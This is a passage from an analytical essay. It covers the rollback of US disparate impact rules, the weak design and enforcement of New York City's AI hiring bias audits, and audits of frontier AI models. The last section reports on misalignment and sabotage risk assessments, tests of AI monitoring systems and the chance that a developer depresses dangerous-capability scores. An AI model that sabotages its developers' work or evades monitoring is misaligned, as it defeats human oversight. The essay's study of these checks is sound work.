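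The burden was real, especially for small firms, but the number of items is weak evidence of whether each one was worthwhile. One of the 34 was the rule about explaining statistical corrections, which the opinion cited as an example of excessive detail. The opinion neither relied on the psychologists' complaints that the science was out of date nor proposed a better standard of proof.

The government's personnel office, OPM, acted first. It removed the Guidelines from its regulations with an interim rule that took effect on July 31 and allowed 60 days for comments afterward, according to NT Lakis' *OPM removes uniform guidelines references from federal hiring regulations*. Federal agencies must still use job-related, professionally developed procedures based on a sound job analysis.

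The EEOC's part took longer. The agency had split the work into two rules, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative Targeting Reporting Requirements, Selection Procedures* (2026), a law firm's client note. One would rescind the Guidelines' interpretation of the law, and the other would end the duty to keep records of how hiring procedures affect each group. By October the agency had sent a proposed rescission to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. It had not issued a final rescission by early December.

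The EEOC moved faster on other rules. The rescission of its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action took effect in July, and in October it voted to rescind 2012 guidance on the use of criminal records in hiring (Colvin, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*, 2026). On December 8 it voted 2–1 to stop requiring large companies to report the race, ethnicity and sex of their workers each year. The agency had used this information for six decades to look for signs of discrimination, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule* (2026). IFEBP's *EEOC Proposes Rescission of Annual Data Reporting; Comments Requested* (2026) reported that the EEOC had argued that the law did not require the reports and that collecting them might be unconstitutional.

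### The case for the old reading

Defenders of disparate impact law can argue that the opinion's presumption in the employer's favor comes close to undoing Congress's decision in 1991 to put the burden of persuasion on the employer. Congress also stated in the 1991 Act that it was adopting the concepts of job-relatedness and business necessity from *Griggs* and other Supreme Court decisions before *Wards Cove*. In one of those decisions, *Albemarle*, the Court rejected an employer's validation study.

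*Griggs* poses another problem for the opinion because the Court struck down diploma and aptitude test requirements, and both are now on the office's list of presumptively job-related requirements. The office replied that Duke Power's segregated jobs and the timing of its tests created a serious risk that the company meant to discriminate. That is a fair reading of the facts, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company even though it accepted a finding that the company had no such intent.

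The opinion's strongest point is that employers did change their decisions because of race to avoid lawsuits, as New Haven did when it discarded its firefighters' exam. Defenders would say the Supreme Court has already dealt with this problem by requiring strong evidence before an employer may make such a change. A court would have to decide whether that safeguard is enough.

### What remains in force

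Disparate impact liability is still in Title VII, and an agency cannot repeal a statute. The Office of Legal Counsel's opinions guide the executive branch but do not bind judges. Since 2024, judges have had to interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reading. This makes the EEOC's old Guidelines harder to defend, but it also means that courts owe no deference to the new position. The opinion expressly left the separate age discrimination law alone.

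Workers can still sue, but without federal investigators, a rejected applicant will have to pay for the statistics and expert witnesses that the EEOC or the Justice Department might once have supplied. If the recordkeeping rule is also eliminated, the employer may not have the figures the applicant needs to prove a disparity.

State law may fill some of the gap. Seyfarth noted that some states require their own workforce reports and expected more states to do so. California's employment regulations had adopted the 1978 Guidelines by reference, so an employer there could not assume they would stop applying when the EEOC withdrew them.

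Federal judges can still consult the old precedents on what makes a good validation study, many of which quote the Guidelines or the EEOC's earlier versions. But the only current national documents on the subject will be the Standards and the Principles, which psychologists write themselves.

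## Have bias audits of hiring AI repeated the pattern?

Bias audits of hiring AI have largely repeated the pattern. In July 2023 New York City began enforcing the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Most employers have published no audit results, and those that do publish can rely on other companies' figures, much as earlier employers relied on other companies' validation studies. The biggest difference is that the city does not require evidence that the software predicts job performance.

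### What Local Law 144 requires

Employers now buy software that ranks résumés, scores recorded interviews or rates applicants' answers to questionnaires. Under New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, an employer may not use such a tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion in the city unless an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and, at least ten business days before using the tool, notify candidates who live in the city.

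The main calculation is the impact ratio, which compares selection rates in the same way as the four-fifths rule. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) gives an example of résumé-screening software. The software advances 412 of 797 white applicants (51.7%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (43.6%), so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 43.6 ÷ 51.7, or 0.84. The auditor does the same for men and women, and for each combination of sex and race. The department described these calculations as consistent with the 1978 Guidelines.

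Some tools give every candidate a score instead of choosing who advances. For these tools, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median for all applicants, then compares the shares. In the department's second example, an employer uses software to score applicants for "culture fit". Of the Hispanic applicants, 64.2% score above the median, compared with 37.5% of the white applicants, a ratio of 0.58.

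Local Law 144 requires the employer to publish its 0.58 but lets it keep scoring applicants for culture fit. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's questions and answers on the law, explains that no specific action has to follow from an audit's results, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

### What the audit leaves out

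Under the 1978 Guidelines, a ratio of 0.58 would normally have led an agency to ask whether culture-fit scores were related to job performance. The city's audit has no such step. Software that assigned scores at random would do very well in it, because with enough applicants about half of every group would score above the median and every impact ratio would be close to 1.

Such a narrow audit is defensible because selection rates are easy to calculate and federal law already dealt with whether a test was job-related. Published rates could also give a rejected applicant the statistics needed to start a disparate impact claim. But the statistics only help if somebody brings the claim, and the EEOC stopped pursuing these cases in 2025.

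The audit covers only race and sex, so it would not detect whether a tool screens out older or disabled applicants. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) notes that the rules also do not specify whether the auditor should examine the software alone or the whole hiring process around it.

Comparing scores at the median works poorly if the employer interviews only the top few candidates. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) made a version of this criticism in *Local Law 144* before enforcement began. They showed that the city's measure can underestimate bias because it ignores differences away from the median. They worked for Holistic AI, a firm that sells these audits.

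Suppose two equally large groups have bell-curve scores whose averages differ by a fifth of a standard deviation. About 54% of the higher-scoring group and 46% of the other will score above the median, so the published audit would show a ratio of 0.85. If the employer interviews only the top 5% of all applicants, it will interview about 6% of the higher-scoring group and 4% of the other, a ratio of about 0.66.

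### Relying on other employers' figures

An employer may rely on an audit that uses other employers' data only if it has never used the tool before or if it gave the auditor data from its own use, however small a share of the total. An employer with three years of its own data, enough for a separate audit, can still rely on a pooled one if it contributes some of that data.

Section 7B of the 1978 Guidelines required an employer that relied on a borrowed study to show that its jobs involved substantially the same work as the jobs in the original study. The city has no similar requirement, and its questions and answers expressly allow companies that hire for different positions to share an audit.

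Employers used to borrow evidence that a test predicted performance, and there is good reason to think such evidence carries over from one workplace to another, at least roughly. Now they can also borrow selection rates, which carry over much less well because they depend on who applies to a company and where it sets its cutoff. In the example below, one company pools its results with those of a much larger group of employers.

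| | White applicants advanced | Black applicants advanced | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Other employers | 500 of 1,000 | 480 of 1,000 | 0.96 |
| Pooled audit | 550 of 1,100 | 510 of 1,100 | 0.93 |

The company can publish the 0.93, and nobody reading its website would learn about the 0.60, the number that matters to its own applicants. A Stanford study suggests that this is a problem in practice. The researchers found that tools can pass bias audits and still discriminate by race and role, as Dunham (2026) reports in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*.

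If there is too little real data, an auditor may use invented or specially collected "test data" instead, and the city has set no requirements for that data. The city also allows test data when an employer does not collect applicants' race and sex, so an employer that never asks can avoid learning how its own applicants fared.

### Employers who decided the law did not apply

The most thorough early check on compliance is *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright and colleagues. In the autumn of 2023 they had 155 Cornell students search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes per site. The researchers confirmed 18 bias audits and 13 notices telling applicants about the software. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

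These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law, because some may not use hiring software and others may have notified applicants by email. The sample also leaned toward companies that hire Cornell graduates. The paper's title refers to the fact that an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer needed one.

The problem comes from how the city defined the tools it covers. Software counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. The law therefore doesn't cover an employer that gives a résumé score the same weight as a recruiter's opinion, though it may cover a competitor using the same software. Justice Powell had described a similar loophole in *Connecticut v. Teal*, where he noted that an employer could blend a test score into one overall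 decision.

Employers used this discretion. Of the 26 that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. Another posted an audit with a long disclaimer explaining why it thought it did not need an audit.

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts for *Auditing Work* (2024) and concluded that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool until most companies considered their tools exempt. Of the 46 comments they counted on one draft of the rules, seven came from companies that build hiring systems, six from employment law firms, four from audit firms and 13 from civil society groups. Labor organizations were barely represented.

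Several auditors told the interviewers that some clients had paid for an audit and then hidden it, even though the law clearly covered their tools. Employers have a financial reason to do this. A single violation costs $500 to $1,500 a day, or at most $547,500 over a year, while a published ratio below 0.80 could become evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case. Employers in the 1970s had a similar reason not to check their tests too closely, but they could not win a disparate impact case without defending the test.

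### What the published audits contained

Wright and colleagues found that only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.80, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market would violate that rule. If the auditors are right, employers were mostly publishing the good results.

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) later collected every audit they could find up to November 2024. After hundreds of hours of searching, they had 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500. Of these audits, 53% had at least one ratio below 0.80. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier result, because an audit contains many ratios. The city's own résumé-screening example has 23, and only one is below 0.80. That ratio, 0.789, is for Native American women,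 of whom there were only 17. The rules let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, so an auditor could omit that ratio.

The bigger problem was that many applicants don't state their race or sex, and 83% of the audits lacked this information for some of the people the software had assessed. In a few, the applicants with no recorded race or sex far outnumbered the rest. The city's example shows how much this can matter, because it leaves out 250 people whose race or sex is unknown. If all of them were Black and the software had rejected them all, the selection rate for Black applicants would be 170 of 640, and the impact ratio would fall from 0.84 to 0.51. If the software had advanced them all, the ratio would be 1.27.

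Gerchick and colleagues did the same calculation for the real audits and found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.80. That is a worst case, because the applicants with missing race or sex data will not all belong to one group. If they resembled the applicants whose race and sex were known, the share would be 28%. Under either assumption, missing data often makes a published ratio of 0.90 much less certain than it looks.

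Some of the audits gave no information about the software's effect on real applicants. Test data appeared in 16% of the reports. In one, the auditor had generated the applicants' scores with a random number function, and in another, the test data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group. The researchers also found identical results in audits posted by different employers, which they called silent duplicates. Employers can have the same results when their data is pooled, but the reports usually didn't explain the duplication.

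Auditors did not all calculate impact ratios the same way. The rules require dividing by the highest rate, so no ratio should be above 1, yet 54% of audits had at least one that was, often because the auditor had chosen a different comparison group. Omissions also made it hard to follow a tool over time. In 62% of audits the researchers could not tell which job the software was for, and 86% lacked the date of first use, which the law requires.

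### Weak enforcement by the city

The city was slow to find violations. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review that called enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's client note *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff looked at 32 companies and found 17 possible violations. The department had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers.

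The department had relied on complaints to find violations and had received two. That count is a poor measure of how many violations there were, because applicants can't complain about screening software if they don't know it was used. Applicants who did know would have had trouble reporting a violation, since city staff sent only three of the Comptroller's 12 test calls to the right place.

The department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI sells bias audits, so it would benefit from tougher enforcement. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), another law firm's warning to clients, also predicts a tougher department, though it concerns the department's work in general. The commissioner, Sam Levine, came from the Federal Trade Commission and has a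 larger budget and staff than before. Even an energetic department would find this law hard to enforce, because to prove a violation it must show how much weight an employer gave a score.

### What vendors claimed about their tools

Hiring software vendors had adopted the four-fifths rule before New York passed its law. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) examined what 18 vendors of algorithmic assessments had disclosed about their products. Many discussed bias, but few published much about how they had validated their assessments.

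Several vendors described adjusting their models to satisfy the rule. They trained a model on data about an employer's workers, then compared the selection rates it produced for each group. If the ratio between two groups' rates fell below 0.80, they removed the inputs that contributed most to the gap and retrained the model, repeating this until the ratio reached 0.80. Nassau County's exam designers had done something similar with their trial tests.

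Removing inputs can improve a model if they had little to do with the job. If they did matter, the model predicts performance less well, and the impact ratio does not measure that loss. The vendor's adjusted ratio may also not hold for a new employer with different applicants. The ban on altering test results by race probably does not apply, because everyone still gets the same score for the same answers. But a vendor that follows the incentives of New York's law could be doing what the Office of Legal Counsel now calls intentional discrimination.

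Since 2019 the public has learned more about selection rates, because of New York City's audits, but not much more about validity. Vendors could probably measure validity more easily than test publishers could in the 1970s. A vendor that trains a model on workers' performance ratings can check the model's predictions against the ratings of workers left out of the training data, but Local Law 144 gives vendors no reason to publish the result.

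Some outside researchers tested something more basic, whether a product scores the same person consistently. *An external stability audit framework to test the validity of personality prediction in AI hiring* (Rhea, Markey and colleagues, 2022) examined two products, Humantic AI and Crystal, that infer personality from a résumé or social media profile. The researchers gave each product material about the same people in different forms and compared the scores. Crystal often inferred different personalities from the PDF and plain-text versions of the same résumé. Humantic AI linked people to outside data, often incorrectly, and kept the links.

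The researchers concluded that neither product could count as a valid test. Strictly, unstable scores limit how well a test can predict performance but don't prove that it predicts nothing. If the correlation between two scorings of the same people is .50, the test's validity coefficient cannot be higher than the square root of .50, or about .71. But an employer has little reason to trust a hiring tool whose results change with the file format, and neither vendor would have had to reveal the problem in a bias audit.

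### Audits as marketing

A vendor may choose and pay the auditor of its own product, as long as the auditor is independent. An auditor may not have worked on the tool, be employed by the vendor or the employer, or have a financial interest in either. The city does not approve auditors or keep a list of them. Three firms, Holistic AI, DCI and BABL AI, produced more than half of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected.

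Vendors then used the results to sell their products. One claimed that its audit had ensured its features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version apparently didn't give the number of applicants in each group. Another audit used only test data, and its dashboard marked every result in green. One auditor announced whether tools had "passed" its standards, even when it lacked race or sex data for most applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which it had failed a tool.

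Publishers' studies of their own integrity tests were flattering too, but the effect is harder to measure in AI audits because the unfavorable ones stay private. Some auditors do more than the minimum. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) describes how some practitioners added checks on how a company manages its software and assesses its risks. By contrast, in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe software that their firm, Eticas, built to streamline the required tests, though they also warn that the data behind the tests were often a problem. An employer that only wants to comply has little reason to pay for the additional checks.

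### Can a vendor be liable?

The city's questions and answers on Local Law 144 make employers, not software vendors, responsible for compliance, though employers usually cannot see the software's code or training data. Title VII likewise put no duties on test publishers.

*Mobley v. Workday* could change that. In 2023, Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells hiring software to many employers. He claimed that its algorithm had discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). Of these traits, a New York City audit would have covered only race.

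Workday was never going to be the plaintiff's employer, but Title VII defines an employer to include its agents. In 2024 the federal judge in California let the case continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent because they had handed it part of their hiring decisions. She rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency. In 2025 she allowed other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim.

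In June 2026 the court again refused to dismiss claims against Workday (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). The claims included disability discrimination and violations of California employment law (Sunil, 2026, *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*). Workday, which is based in California, had argued that the state's civil rights laws did not apply. The judge called this argument "odd" because it seemed to expose the company to the laws of every other state and country instead (Law360, *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*).

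None of these rulings found that Workday discriminated. Workday may still be able to show that its customers made the decisions, or that its software did not cause the rejections. But if the agent theory survives, one lawsuit could challenge software that thousands of employers use, and the vendor would have to defend its evidence in court. Under the old arrangement, rejected applicants had to challenge the same test one employer at a time.

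In a second case, *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, applicants are testing whether a company that scores job seekers has to follow the Fair Credit Reporting Act, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*. That law gives people rights over reports that others compile about them, including the right to dispute mistakes. An applicant could use it without proving discrimination.

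### Rules in other states

Illinois regulates the outcomes of hiring AI, whereas New York only asks employers to report them. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act, in force since January 2026, prohibit discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and require employers to give notice when they use it.

California regulators were also increasing their scrutiny of AI hiring tools by July 2026 (PYMNTS, *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias*, 2026). The state had adopted the 1978 Guidelines in its own employment regulations, which gives applicants there a basis for demanding evidence that a tool is job-related. At the end of September, a bill called the "No Robo Bosses Act" was awaiting the governor's signature. It would stop employers from using AI alone to fire or discipline workers, but that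 provision does not cover hiring.

### What is different this time

Employers are avoiding regulation again, but in a different way. They have less reason to give up their software than they once had to give up their tests. Most can keep it and decide that it isn't a covered tool, which costs them nothing and doesn't change how applicants are treated.

One old practice has not returned. There is no sign in the published audits that vendors use within-group scoring, which Congress banned in 1991.

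Under the older rules, employers who had to defend their tests also paid for thousands of comparisons between scores and job performance, and psychologists eventually used those studies to find out where tests worked and where the profession had exaggerated. New York City's bias audits add nothing to that knowledge. If hiring software stopped predicting performance, as the GATB partly seemed to, the audits would not show it.

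New York, on the other hand, made employers publish their audits. Validation reports mostly stayed in company files, and psychologists took decades to agree that they had been correcting their figures wrongly. Gerchick and colleagues could describe the main faults in the city's audits within two years because anyone with enough patience could find the audits. They have put their data online. But some audits are already disappearing, because employers often post a new one at the same web address as the old one, and the city keeps no public archive.

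Industry also had more success in New York than in Washington in 1978, when the agencies refused most of what employers asked for. The city did not give way on everything. Its final rules widened the definition of machine learning and made auditors report how many people had no recorded race or sex, a figure researchers used to show how uncertain the ratios are. But the final rules also kept the narrow test of how much weight an employer gives the software, which mattered more than those changes.

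It is too early to know whether the city's standard will stay in force after the knowledge behind it is out of date, as the federal one did. The city's standard depends on federal rules that are disappearing. Its 2023 rules take their race and sex categories from the workforce report that the EEOC voted to stop requiring in December 2026, and their impact ratio formula from Guidelines that the EEOC is trying to rescind.

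## Does the record apply to audits of the most advanced AI models?

The record is a good guide to how these audits use evidence and who controls it, but not to how bad the harm could be or how quickly the evidence goes out of date.

A bias audit compares selection rates for one kind of decision. Audits of general-purpose models are broader because these models can write software, answer medical questions and carry out tasks on the internet for hours. To judge whether a model could help cause a disaster, auditors look for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, and for misalignment, a tendency to act against the intentions of the model's developers and users.

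### How the checks work

Developers do most of the testing themselves. Much of it uses benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, much like employment tests.

Outside evaluators test what the developer gives them access to. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's developer, Anthropic, launched it in June 2026. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that every public model METR had tested had failed. The tasks were too easy to show the limits of the model's abilities, so METR also relied on the trend in earlier models and a little extra information from Anthropic. It concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

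Some developers also argue in published risk reports that the danger from their models is low. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is 186 pages long and covers misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. The misalignment section makes eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that monitoring would probably catch most of the harm they might try to do. This kind of case resembles construct evidence in employment testing, because its conclusion depends on a chain of argument and no single number can settle it.

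### When can one model's results stand in for another's?

Developers release new models every few months and would rather not repeat every test, so they reuse evidence in several ways.

One way to extend an audit result is to apply it to weaker models. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued in February 2026 that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 "or a less capable Anthropic model" automating research was very low. This is reasonable for abilities, since a weaker model can seldom do what a stronger one cannot. It is less safe for behavior. The newer models tested alongside Mythos 5 in the autumn behaved better than it did, so bad behavior does not simply increase with each new model.

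Developers also apply results to models that do not exist yet. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how Anthropic assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would sabotage its work, and argued that its conclusion also covered future models within a specified scope. Like the use of a borrowed validation study, this argument depends on how well the developer shows that the new case resembles the old one.

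The loosest form of borrowing treats a developer's general record as evidence. In its August report, Anthropic claims that experience with its earlier models makes unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment unlikely in the current ones. This reasoning is close to validity generalization. Past experience is some evidence, but an average can change without anyone knowing why, as the GATB's average validity did. One limit Anthropic lists for its argument is that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

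The European Union has a rule for when AI developers can borrow safety evidence from another model. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, and they can show compliance by following a voluntary code that independent experts drafted for the European Commission. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires a developer to use qualified outside evaluators unless it cannot find any or the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The conditions for the exemption based on a reference model are much like those for borrowed studies in the 1978 Guidelines.

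| | Borrowed hiring study (1978 Guidelines) | "Similarly safe or safer" model (EU code) |
|---|---|---|
| Original evidence | The study met the standards for a local study | The developer has good grounds to consider the reference model's risks acceptable |
| Similarity | Workers at both sites do substantially the same major work | The new model creates no materially different way for the harm to happen, and no known difference in its design, abilities or safeguards would raise the risk |
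| New measurements | None of job performance | The new model scores no higher on quick benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin |
| Other doubts | Nothing else is likely to affect validity significantly | The developer has no other reason to expect a higher risk |

The code is stricter than New York City's law on hiring software, under which companies filling different jobs can share an audit. But the condition about "known" differences is easiest to meet for a developer that has not looked hard for differences. Developers also do not have to publish summaries of their safety documents for exempted models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. So when a developer wrongly decides that two models are alike, the public may have neither an outside test nor a summary that could reveal the mistake. The Commission's AI Office can still demand the developer's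 reasoning.

A full counterpart to a job analysis would have to compare the settings in which models are used as well as the models themselves. Suppose a developer tests a model that only answers questions, then releases it with a web browser, access to a company's email accounts and permission to work overnight. Its benchmark scores may stay the same even though its job has changed. An evaluator would want to know what the model can reach, how long it works without a person checking, which safeguards are switched on and who is using it. The Sixth Circuit wanted something similar from Atlas Paper Box, which had not properly studied what its clerks did.

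An employer who studied only 30 workers often failed to prove that a useful test worked. Small samples can instead help AI developers, because a comparison of two models on a few tasks may miss a real difference. Suppose the reference model can solve 50% of the tasks of some dangerous kind and the new model can solve 70%. The standard comparison of two percentages would miss the difference more than half the time on a benchmark of 38 tasks, but would almost always find it with 200. The code's "negligible" margin should stop developers from treating every statistically insignificant increase as no increase, but the AI Office would have to enforce that reading.

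### Do the tests measure what they are supposed to?

For decades, psychologists checked employment tests against supervisors' ratings, a poor measure of performance. AI evaluators often have nothing as good to check their benchmarks against.

The most systematic evidence comes from *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), in which 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. They looked for construct validity, meaning evidence that a score represents the ability it is supposed to measure.

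Only 53.4% of the articles gave any such evidence, and some of it was thin, such as a claim that the design captured what users wanted. To compare models, 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 31.2% of the articles compared their results with a more realistic setting. About a fifth of the articles didn't define what they were measuring, and almost half of the definitions in the rest were contested. Harmlessness, for example, has no agreed definition.

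Bean and colleagues give an example of how a score can mislead. The AIME, a mathematics competition for students, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to work with. A model's score on those problems will not predict how well it handles large numbers.

The review has limits. When two experts assessed the same 46 articles, their agreement was .52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The benchmarks in the review are academic, and many are now old. Developers may design their tests for dangerous abilities more carefully.

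For its February 2026 report, Anthropic surveyed its own staff about how useful the model was in their research. METR (2026) objected that the sample was small, the answer choices too coarse and the framing poor, and that earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing response as a negative one. Albemarle Paper's study had a similar weakness, because its supervisors had no clear standard for what made one worker better than another.

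Anthropic's staff at least used the model every day. An employer could also watch the people it hired and find out, imperfectly, whether the test had been right. But if a test measures whether a model would help build a biological weapon, nobody can check the results by counting the weapons built. Such tests have no validity coefficient, so evaluators have to justify them by the content of the tasks.

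### Choosing the best of many tries

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The paper found that some developers could privately test many versions of a model at once without having to publish all the results. Meta had tested 27 private versions on the main leaderboard and 16 more on the image leaderboard.

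Testing many versions and publishing only the best score raises the published score even if no version is better than the others. Suppose 27 versions are equally good and each rating has a standard error of 10 points. The highest of the 27 ratings will be about 20 points too high on average. The 1978 Guidelines warned employers who tried several tests about the same problem.

Testing many versions can also be ordinary product development. If the versions differ, the developer is right to release the one people prefer, and new votes after the release should gradually remove the part of its score that came from luck. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticized. But their complaint about unequal treatment is still valid, because a developer that can submit 27 versions has an advantage over one that submits a single model.

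The leaderboard measures popularity rather than safety, and developers want high scores on it. On a test of dangerous abilities, a developer may instead want a low score, to support a claim that its new model is no more dangerous than the old one. The developer could get a low score without cheating, by giving the model less time, fewer attempts or weaker tools. Outsiders would need records of every run and its settings to notice, just as critics of Nassau County's police exam needed results for the parts its designers had discarded.

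### Evaluators who need the developer's permission

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published by METR in October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that section of Anthropic's August report. They thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July, but attributed this mostly to the models' limited abilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. If limited ability is the main protection, each more capable model weakens the case that the risk is low, even if nothing else changes.

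The reviewers had read a private version of the report, and examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public version would therefore have had too favorable a view of the monitoring. Publishers' own studies of integrity tests similarly gave employers too favorable a view of the tests.

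Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They described their work as "relatively lightweight" because it was based only on the internal report.

Anthropic then gave METR much more access. The company explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that because some safety information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors, it would show that information to evaluators and let them publish reasoned conclusions. Six METR employees moved into Anthropic's offices with company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic kept the right to require some redactions.

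METR used that access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reported that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help its competitors. METR was allowed to disclose that redactions had happened, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

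METR also published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outsiders have only part of the evidence they would need to judge this significant disagreement.

Wider access therefore let METR see more but gave the public little more evidence. Employers who bought tests in the 1970s had a similar problem with publishers, and the agencies told them not to accept a publisher's reputation as proof that a test was valid. The public now has to rely partly on METR's reputation. METR has a better claim to trust than a publisher selling its own test, because it publishes criticism of the companies it reviews.

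SE Gyges argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR is still not independent enough. METR disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thought that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also objected that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

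The last objection is the strongest, because it doesn't depend on anyone's character. Anthropic's conditions for independence rule out evaluators who hold equity in the company. But an evaluator that takes no money from a developer still needs the developer's models, documents and permission to return. This was also true in the pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR reported that, except where it noted otherwise, no redacted information had been important to its conclusions, but the developers had joined voluntarily.

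Bad evidence also has milder consequences for a developer than it had for an employer. In May 2026 METR published a review of Anthropic's February argument about automated research. It called the evidence inadequate but accepted the conclusion, partly because of its own later tests of the model. The October review of misalignment had reached much the same verdict. Such reasoning is honest, since a bad argument can have a true conclusion. But when Albemarle Paper brought a bad study to court, the study failed as a defense even though the tests might have been useful.

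### Evidence that expires within months

Duke Power adopted the Wonderlic in 1965, and Atlas Paper Box was still using it two decades later. Psychologists could spend years collecting studies of such a test because it stayed much the same. AI models are replaced too quickly for anyone to collect 515 studies of one. Anthropic's February 2026 report covered Opus 4.6 and weaker models. By April the company had written a new risk assessment for a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and by June it had launched Mythos 5.

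The main danger in employment testing was that rules outlived the science behind them, but with advanced AI, the evidence can go out of date even if the rules are good. In its June 2026 progress report, METR (2026) considered regularly assessing a whole company more promising than checking each model at its public release. Company-wide assessments would also cover models that the company uses internally before selling them.

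One advantage of the speed is that people can correct errors quickly. Psychologists took decades to agree that their estimates for ability tests were too high. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Mythos Preview, Anthropic clarified that its trial attacks had tested one key component of its monitoring system rather than the whole system. The correction was important because results for one component are weak evidence of how well the rest works.

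Developers can also change their own standards quickly. Revising the 1978 Guidelines required four agencies to agree, and they never did. Anthropic updated its thresholds for automated research and for biological and chemical weapons between its two 2026 risk reports. Some revision is necessary when models change this fast. But a company that writes its own thresholds can change one just as its models approach it, and outsiders will struggle to tell whether it did so for scientific or commercial reasons.

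### Harm without a base rate

Disparate impact is a difference between two groups' selection rates, and anyone with the hiring records can calculate it. No AI model has caused a catastrophe of the kind that audits of the most advanced models are meant to prevent, so auditors have no rate to measure.

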